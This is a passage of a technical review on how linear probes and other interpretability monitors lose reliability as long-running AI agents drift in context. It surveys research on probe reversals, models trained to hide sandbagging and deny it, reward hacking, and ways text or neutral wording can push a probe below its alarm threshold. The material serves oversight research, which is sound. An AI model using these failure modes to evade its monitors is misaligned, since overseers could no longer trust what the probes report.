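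Nobody has shown that reachable activations fill their space in this way, and limits on context length make their number finite, though enormous. If an activation has 4,096 components and we divide the range of each into ten steps, we get $10^{4096}$ cells. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, more than enough to put one in every cell. In practice the prompts' activations surely cluster in a small part of the space, but the count alone doesn't rule out reaching any region with text. The count also makes SipIt's failure at the first token less informative. The model can produce only one activation per vocabulary entry at that position, so large gaps are inevitable. An agent that has run for ten hours may be at its hundred-thousandth token, where far more activations are possible.

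A probe also ignores most of the activation. If text produces $h'$ and steering produces $h$, the difference between the probe's scores is

$$|w \cdot h' - w \cdot h| \le \|w\| \, \|h' - h\|.$$

Text that brings the activation near a steered one therefore brings the score near as well. Two distant activations can also have the same score, because differences at right angles to $w$ don't affect it. Text can therefore mislead a probe by pushing the score across a threshold, without reproducing a steered state, and the theorem places no limit on that. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close text can get to a steered activation to future work. Their proof excludes quantised models, which store numbers at low precision, though their tests on one gave similar results.

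There is direct evidence that text can push a chosen readout. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searched for readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron or an arbitrary direction in activation space. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved on such searches when targeting sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Its prompts were ten tokens long, and a run took about 80 seconds on one GPU.

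These methods measure the activations at every step, which an agent at work normally can't do. The prompts with the strongest effect also tend to be the least fluent. *ContextBench* (2025) notes that earlier methods that produced fluent text could not target chosen activations, and that a leading method that could target them did not enforce fluency. An agent's notes are fluent, so it can probably reach a narrower range of readouts while doing its job than a search can.

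Ordinary instructions have some of the same effect as steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates prompts by adding a single direction to the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. This works for some prompts, including ones that set a persona, but not for more complex instructions. Common steering methods imitated prompts poorly. The path that steering takes also matters. For questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along a curved surface fitted to the model's natural activations. Steering along the surface gave outputs much closer to natural ones. Engineers should therefore worry more about a probe failure on that surface than about one off it.

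### Movement along the Assistant Axis

How far does ordinary conversation move a model? Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for the model's default behaviour as a helpful assistant, and defined the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between the averages:

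$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

The projection of an activation onto the axis $v$ measures how assistant-like the model's current state is. The axis is fairly closely aligned with the direction in which the roles differ most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them take on new identities more often, and Qwen described a made-up human past as its own.

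Another language model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The pattern held for all three models and for three simulated users.

The model's internal state seems to depend most on the latest message. Lu and colleagues could predict the position of the next reply from the content of the user's message alone with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, but could predict the change from the previous reply with an $R^2$ of only 0.10. The previous state seems to have little direct effect on the next one, although earlier turns do influence what the user says next. A different kind of message can also return the model to the assistant range. In one case,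 a series of plain how-to questions did this after Qwen had been playing a broker of illegal information, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the trials. For a coding agent, though, the latest message may be its own summary, which can keep the model in its current state.

Drift along this axis has consequences for safety. The further a role had moved the model from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the next turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. To limit this, the researchers introduced *activation capping*, which replaces each activation by

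$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

with $v$ scaled to length one. If the projection is 2 and the limit $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. A projection already above 5 stays as it is. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role data, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts designed to draw the model into a harmful persona, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

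But capping complicates monitoring. After a cap, the readout along the axis can't fall below $\tau$, no matter how strongly the context pushes it, so engineers would need to measure drift before the first capped layer. Other probes in later layers would receive edited activations, which may not match those produced by any text, so engineers would have to revalidate those probes.

Coding may also be less stable than these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. Another model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. In tests on one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30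 lower after the real text than after meaningless filler of the same length.

The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was writing about code, whereas Ding and colleagues looked at its answers to personal questions afterwards. But the effect in real sessions doesn't look like gradual drift. It was often present at the earliest measurement, compaction did not reliably remove it, and shuffled text or text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect. One short exchange that restated the assistant's role usually reversed it, though results from control messages suggested that the interruption itself was partly responsible.

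Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, looked at the shape of the movement inside three models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. They recorded the activation $h_t$ at the end of each user message and computed the cosine of the angle between successive changes:

$$\kappa_t = \cos(h_t - h_{t-1},\; h_{t-1} - h_{t-2}).$$

$\kappa_t$ would be near 1 if the activations moved steadily in one direction, and would average about $-0.5$ if each turn's activation were an independent draw around a fixed centre. The medians were negative for most task and model pairs, so the states tended to double back, which fits the latest message having the most influence. Failed runs doubled back more than successful ones. Their states also spread out less as the run went on, a difference that was significant in every setting except airline customer service. Prompting the model to reason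 more at turns with these warning signs raised success on a customer service benchmark from 24.1% to 39.6%.

### Drift in style, beliefs and goals

Other studies measure drift in what models write, which is weaker evidence about activations but covers stronger models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and used a separate embedding model to convert each reply into a list of 384 numbers. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved over time towards a region characteristic of that model, which they call an *attractor*. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did discussions in which neither copy had to take a side.

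Their numerical measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the mean squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they take a value above 1 as a sign of separation. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the centres of the two sets of replies, the measure equals

$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{W_A}.$$

The score is above 1 for any two models whose replies vary at all. Two models with identically distributed replies would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence for attractors.

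When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the replies they gave when debating themselves. The effect ranged from 68% closer to slightly further apart. Some models also moved more than others, with Claude Haiku moving about 27% of the way towards its partners' attractors on average and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%. An agent that delegates work to a different model could therefore pick up some of that model's habits and pass on its own.

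Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a good argument should sometimes change an answer.

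Models also changed their answers, though by less, when they only read and nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions, and the other five models changed between 6.7% and 18.4%. When the models did their own web research, they changed only 1.7% to 10.8%, probably because the research agent kept only short excerpts and summaries. This is weak evidence that agents that compact their context would also change less.

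To find the sentences responsible, Geng and colleagues then ran a smaller test on texts that had strong effects, redacting up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 still changed at least 83% of its answers after conservative texts. The overall framing seems to have mattered more than particular facts, so engineers may not be able to undo a shift by deleting one bad note. In conversations of different lengths, models' stated beliefs changed early, while their choices when using tools kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A probe for what a model believes could therefore show no change while the model's behaviour is still changing.

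In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal. An agent ran a simulated investment fund and had to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. The researchers scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that served the goal) to 1 (all of it in stocks that didn't). Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed close to 0.

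The result changed when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some versions with reasoning enabled identified the right goal but didn't pursue it fully, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a related test, several models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones they had inherited. Results differed again in a simulated emergency room, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

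One experiment comes close to the case of a long-running agent, which inherits its own history rather than a weaker model's. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The earlier steps were correct when the agent took them, so the experiment tests inertia rather than accumulated error. It is still a reason to worry about the translation agent if the user changes the instructions halfway through the day.

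### Returning to the task

Models sometimes correct themselves when steered off topic, which McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call *endogenous steering resistance*. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, they asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards an unrelated one. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering was still active.

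Steered models seldom restart and improve their answers. Llama 3.3 70B visibly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials and improved its answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved theirs in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so restarting is not just a habit. These figures exclude any recovery without an explicit restart.

To test what triggers the correction, the researchers gave the same model, without steering, the beginnings of off-topic answers. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The model's own off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a restart, and the model did not need to detect the change in its activations.

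Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. With steering active and no earlier text, answers scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. They scored 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered run and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The model's own wording may help more than a generic passage, or the correction may involve some internal process. Setting 26 sparse autoencoder features to zero cut the restart rate by a quarter, while zeroing random features did not, which gives some support for an internal contribution.

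This resistance gives an agent some protection, and engineers can strengthen it. Telling Llama to stop if it noticed it was off topic raised its rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. But correction depends on a visible mistake, so drift that misleads a probe without making the text look wrong would not trigger it. The resistance could also interfere with useful interventions such as activation capping because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the model can't distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones.

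### Towards failure regions, or only away from familiar text

These studies show that text can move a model far from its starting state, and probably outside the reference distribution of many explanation tools. Whether the model also enters a failure region depends on the direction it moves. None of the studies checked whether an explanation tool remained faithful as the model drifted.

Suppose an activation shifts by $\delta$ while the property a probe is supposed to detect stays the same. The probe's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. If $w$ has length one and $\delta$ points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the typical change is about $\|\delta\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a shift of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 0.16. If the shift has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $w$, the change is 3, nearly twenty times as large.

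Real drift is unlikely to be random. In Lu and colleagues' models, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, and traits such as "transparent" and "subversive" lay towards opposite ends of the Assistant Axis. A deception probe could easily overlap with that axis, in which case a conversation about the model's own nature would change the score even if the model stayed honest. That might only cause false alarms. For the translation agent, drift would be dangerous if it lowered the reward-hacking score while the hacking continued, but no measurements so far show that drift favours that direction.

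A weaker reason to expect drift and tool failure to go together is that contexts in which an agent is stuck or acting on a false premise are probably rare in the short chats engineers use for validation. If the agent's states also vary less when it is failing, as Liang and colleagues found, the probe will receive similar activations turn after turn, which makes a long series of identical misses more likely. Engineers could test whether drift does more than make inputs unfamiliar by planting known reward hacks in long runs and comparing the probe's errors there with its errors on equally unusual text that no agent wrote. A change of context can reverse the reading as well as add noise for at least one kind of readout, probes that detect whether a statement is true.

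## Probes whose readings change with the context

A linear probe computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that engineers choose. After training, the direction $w$, the offset $b$ and the threshold stay the same in every context, so anyone who relies on the score assumes that the direction still represents what it did in training.

Suppose a probe detects lies. Let $\mu_1$ be the model's average activation when it lies and $\mu_0$ its average when it is honest, both on the reference distribution. The average scores then differ by $G = w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. If a new context shifts the first average by $\delta_1$ and the second by $\delta_0$, the gap becomes

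$$G' = G + w \cdot (\delta_1 - \delta_0).$$

When a new context shifts the scores of lies and honest answers equally, lies still score higher, but the old threshold is in the wrong place. Engineers can fix this with a few labelled examples from the new context. When the shifts differ, the gap between the two sets of scores can disappear or reverse, and then moving the threshold won't help.

For normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a gap $G$, the AUC is $\Phi(G/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A gap of two standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.92, and a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers catches 37% of lies. If a new context lowers every score by one standard deviation, the AUC is still 0.92, but the same threshold catches only 9% of lies. If the context reverses the gap, the AUC falls to 0.08, and a lie usually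 scores lower than an honest answer.

### A conversation that reverses the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reversals of this kind in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others about the topic of a particular conversation. They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. Supplying the answers let them examine ones the model would never have chosen. They trained a probe on the general questions to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones.

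To summarise the results, they used a margin score. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

The offset $b$ cancels in each difference, so a negative margin means the direction itself gives the wrong order, and a new threshold can't correct it. A few large reversals could make the sum negative, but the reversal was still clear when the researchers plotted the two kinds of answer separately.

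The researchers' first test used a short prompt in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model then gets two easy questions wrong. After this prompt, the probe scored non-factual answers to new science questions as more factual than the correct ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed too. One explanation is that the probes had learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true or ethical one. The researchers therefore retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to give the same reading with or without the instruction.

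The retrained probe still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The researchers added this one partly because its questions have clearer answers. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

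Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often Lampinen and colleagues found that it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
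| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

This pattern makes it harder to check a probe while an agent is running. An obvious check is to insert a few general questions with known answers and see whether the scores look normal. In both of these conversations, the probe would have passed that check even though its readings on the topic under discussion were backwards.

The researchers took both conversations from elsewhere and presented them to Gemma as its own history. When they reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, the reading reversed in much the same way. So a false history in an agent's context could have this effect even if another model wrote it.

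Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. When the user asked for science fiction and the model replied with a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them somewhat more. An agent's notes are presented as a true record of its work, so they are probably closer to the conversations than to the stories.

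Larger models changed more. The 12B version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4B version changed little, perhaps because small models use long contexts less well. Either way, these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions no better than chance even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test it further.

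Probes trained without labels were also unreliable when the context changed. *Contrast-consistent search* looks for a direction that gives consistent answers across yes/no questions, without using labels for which answers are true. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified general facts well with no earlier text. After a long conversation, many of the probes from these runs did worse than chance, even on general facts.

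The effect of steering can also reverse from one long context to another. The researchers found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" when they added it with no earlier text. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it kept its usual effect.

### What the reversed reading means

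The model's answers changed along with the probe's readings, so the probe may still have been measuring something real. Lampinen and colleagues think it tracked the role the model was playing. Their best evidence is a scripted argument in which two copies of a model debate whether they are conscious. The reading switched with the side the model was speaking for, and the model's knowledge is unlikely to have changed with every message. On this view, the direction still carries information but is wrongly labeled "factual".

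A probe that follows the model's current role is useful for predicting what the model will say, but it is a poor lie detector. It gives a reassuring score when the model says something false that fits the role.

In one case, the probe's readings did not match the model's behaviour. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message asking the model to review its replies for problems, followed by a reply in which it criticised them. The readings for chakra questions then moved partway back to normal. The margin for general facts fell, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. Following the role therefore does not fully explain what the probe measures.

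The study has other limits. Each conversation needed its own set of questions, so the researchers tested only a few conversations and a few concepts. They took the readings after the answer had appeared, which makes it hard to show that the direction influences the answer. The steering tests don't settle this either, because they used a different token. Asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. The mechanism behind the reversals is unknown. The main conversations also involved role-play or pressure to say strange things, unlike ordinary work such as a day of translating code.

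von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked more directly whether probes follow a role or the model's default beliefs. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and then as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the false answers from the true ones well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could do this just by recognising the prompt, because every false answer followed an instruction to play a character.

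They removed that clue by placing both answers after the same character prompt. One probe, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Another, which uses the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. These two probes now tended to score the character's falsehoods as more truthful than the facts, while two other probes hardly changed.

The researchers traced part of the problem to ordinary training data, where a true answer usually also follows instructions, so a probe can learn either property. In one test, they asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, and the exception had failed elsewhere because its scores were reversed.

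They then trained a new probe on simple facts and on examples in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the original character test and on the version with a shared prompt, and stayed above 0.90 on all three models. So a direction for the assistant's default beliefs seems to persist during role-play, at least in short exchanges.

This is encouraging, but Lampinen and colleagues also included opposite-day examples for a similar reason, and their probe still reversed. Both studies tested Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe uses the token that ends the model's reply instead of the word "Yes" or "No", and they tested it only on single questions and answers. Running it on the chakras conversation would show whether better training data solves the problem in general or only in short contexts.

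Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that role-play can leave truth-probe readings largely unchanged. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and used the probes to score claims that are now known to be false but that those figures would have believed, such as Darwin's view that an aether carries light. Fine-tuning the model to play a figure raised these claims' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Prompting it to play the figure also had little effect, though these claims' scores fell less than those of similar falsehoods the figure would have rejected.

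In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. This kind of fine-tuning had a larger effect. It raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the role-play fine-tuning.

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues placed the answers in the model's. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements. A more important difference may be that a prompt only assigns a role, while a long conversation contains many claims that appear to be the model's own.

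The translation agent's probe could also confuse reward hacking with disobedience. Suppose engineers trained it on cases where every hack broke an instruction. The probe might then partly learn to detect disobedience. If the agent's notes wrongly record that the user agreed to skip the failing tests, skipping them becomes a way of following instructions, and such a probe would give the same hack a lower score.

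### Typing errors and the reading position

Much smaller changes to a text can also make a probe less accurate. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious requests from the activation at the end of the user's message. It caught 97.4% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. They then added about three ordinary slips to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark. Detection fell to 85.4% at the same false alarm rate. Models usually still understood the requests the same way. A judge model found the same intent in 94.6% of the pairs it compared, although that figure includes messages with much heavier errors.

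The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so someone who looked only at the AUC would miss most of the damage. The slips lowered the scores of some malicious messages below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch them would cause more false alarms, so a new threshold couldn't recover the original performance.

A typing error can have a large effect on a probe's reading if it is close to the token where the probe reads. Errors rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. An error in the middle of a long message therefore has little effect on a reading at the end.

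This suggests repairing the probe by taking the reading later. The researchers added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retrained the probe to use the activation at the end of it. The software then discards the passage, so it never affects the model's reply. Detection was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with slips. Training the original probe on messages with typing errors left detection at 93.8%. A more complex classifier at the original position did no better than the linear one.

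Probes that combine activations from the whole message, a design from Google's work on probes for its Gemini models, lost at most half a point. But when the researchers put an error in every second word, the version that took a plain average lost 16.8 points, because averaging works only when most of the tokens are normal. Two versions that could give more weight to some tokens lost about 4 points.

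Position also matters when other text follows a lie. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on statements and on short conversations that ended with a truth or a lie. The probes worked well on other short conversations but very poorly when brief small talk followed the lie. They had already subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which removes any shift common to true and false statements, so the failure lay in the direction itself.

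The results improved greatly when every conversation ended with the same request to consider whether it contained lies. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit must have come from making every conversation end the same way. Both models had eight billion parameters and the lies were simple, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

Engineers could use a similar ending each time they check a long-running agent, which might help when a hack happened many steps before the check. It probably wouldn't prevent the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, because their readings also came after a short question and answer in a fixed format, and the earlier conversation still changed the result.

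### New datasets and trained liars

David and colleagues found that new datasets hurt the probes' performance more than typing errors did. When they trained probes on all but one of their message datasets and tested them on the one left out, the AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typing errors. The fixed passage helped here too, but it only raised detection from 38.9% to 47.2% at a 1% false alarm rate.

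Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict which of a model's answers were unreliable. They scored each probe by discarding answers in order of the probe's uncertainty and measuring how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 1 matches the best possible order, and 0 is no better than chance. These are their results for a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

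| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mix of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Some of the signal remained after every change for short answers, but it almost disappeared for long answers, which are closer to what an agent produces. The choice of marking method explains some of this drop. After training on the mix of other datasets, the score was 0.03 with an automatic measure of factual consistency and 0.14 with a language model as the judge.

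Probes trained separately on each dataset still worked well, so the activations still contained the information, but the relationship between activations and correct answers differed between datasets. This is the same kind of problem as the reversal during a conversation, though here the change usually weakened the probe's reading rather than reversing it.

Some design choices made little difference on familiar data but a large difference on unfamiliar data. For short answers, a last-layer probe scored 0.54 when trained on the same dataset and −0.14 when trained on a different task, while a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 and 0.35. Averaging activations over the whole response also generalized better than using only the last token. Engineers who validate only on familiar data would have little reason to choose the more reliable design.

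The model's probability for its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 for short answers and beat nearly every probe on unfamiliar data. Stacey and colleagues therefore built a monitor that relies less on the probe as the activation moves further from the training data. This worked well for short answers, but for long answers the model's own probability was no better than chance, so the monitor had nothing useful to fall back on.

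How well lie detectors work also depends on the type of lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is encouraging for probes because it suggests that capable models represent their own dishonesty more clearly.

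The probes did worse on models trained to lie. The researchers built 13 versions of two Qwen models with hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly at maths, and trained them to deny those behaviours. They checked the models' written reasoning for signs that the models knew what they were hiding. One activation probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

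The first probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUC was still 0.75, so lies tended to score higher than honest answers. If the scores were normally distributed, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold using ordinary instructions, and it was wrong for these models. They also found a mistake in the threshold code of an earlier study of deception probes, and correcting it lowered that study's detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

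A model that judged the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. The other detectors might compare better in cases where the model being tested doesn't write its reasoning down.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) later reported that probes trained on a wider range of deception were highly effective on Cooney and colleagues' hidden-goal models, where earlier probes had done worse. So the activations contained more evidence of lying than the earlier probes could detect. But broader training may not be enough for every kind of lie. *Telling FIBS* cites work by Boxo and colleagues and by Natarajan and colleagues suggesting that models may represent different kinds of deception differently, or along many directions at once.

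### Alarming words and other surface cues

A probe may also learn the words that usually accompany a property instead of the property itself. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using probes for harmful requests on four models. The training data paired harmful requests with safe ones that used the same alarming words, such as asking how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. The probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on this kind of data, while a classifier that used only the text reached 0.73. The activations therefore gave the probes information that the words alone did not.

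On a new set of requests, the probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank. The classifier scored 0.64 and the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Engineers who measured false alarms only on ordinary instructions would conclude the probes were very accurate.

A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in the original data caught only 19% to 34% in the new collection. A harmful request may therefore score low only because its wording differs from that of the original data.

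*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier evidence that deception probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions often flag fiction and role-play. Those probes may have learned to recognise creative writing more than an intention to deceive.

An agent's own vocabulary could interfere with a probe in the same way. If the translation agent writes notes about how to avoid cheating on the tests, a probe that responds to words about cheating may raise a false alarm. After enough of these, the engineers might raise the threshold and then miss a real hack that the agent describes in neutral terms, such as "simplified the test setup". This could happen even if the agent knew nothing about the probe.

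### Probes that carry over to new models and tasks

Probes can also still work after large changes to the model. Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe keeps working when a company replaces its model. He applied probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. On the original kind of data, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

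This happened even though the direction separating harmful requests from safe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, and the two groups of activations were equally round clouds, a probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation available in the new model. For the successors trained on reasoning, that share would be 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's direction and so couldn't affect the score.

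The size of the rotation poorly predicted whether a probe still worked. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites work in which the geometry of probe directions did predict transfer between topics, but within a single model. Tsatsos compared different models on the same topic. It is safer to test the old probe on labelled examples than to infer its accuracy from the angle of rotation. The threshold needs testing too, because on the successor models trained on reasoning, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

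Goodfire's reward-hacking probes are closer to the translation example. The researchers found the probes' direction by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They report that the probes generalise well beyond this data and catch hacks that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss. This is strong evidence that a probe built from simple examples can work on realistic agent tasks.

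The researchers also looked for internet text that strongly activated the direction. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests at the expense of ordinary performance. This supports the label, since the passage is about gaming a measure but is unrelated to the artificial code examples. It also shows that reading about such behaviour can activate the direction, so a high score during a run doesn't by itself show that the agent is gaming a measure.

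Researchers could fairly easily test how context affects these probes. They have plenty of real hacks to study, since Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three capable open models and three agent benchmarks. They could compare the probes' detection rates early and late in long runs, and check whether misses cluster after the agent has summarised its own work.

A probe can also find the correct answer when the model makes a mistake. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of names and actions, followed by a block of random tokens, and asked which action belonged to one of the names. On the questions that models got wrong, a probe still found the correct action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. When the researchers kept the same list and asked about each name in turn, the probe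 found the matching action about half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a probe that picked a recent word.

They then used disagreement between the probe and the model as a warning that the model's answer was wrong. With the probe frozen, this warning stayed more accurate than the model's confidence on all six models, whether they changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of it. When they made two of these changes at once, it was more accurate on five of the six.

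This probe did not simply follow the model's answer, whereas a probe that tracks the current role would. But the task was artificial, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the information the probe recovered stayed fixed throughout each test. Ravulapalli and colleagues report a limit to this result when a later instruction replaces one of the original pairs. Long-running agents often face such changes, for example when a user withdraws a permission that is still recorded in the agent's notes.

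## Attributions that change while the output stays the same

Suppose the translation agent skips a failing test at hour ten, and the engineers want to know whether it followed the user's instructions or relied on its own mistaken note from hour three. A probe's score won't settle this, but an attribution might, because it divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. However, two nearly identical inputs can produce the same output and very different attributions.

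### Gradients and curvature

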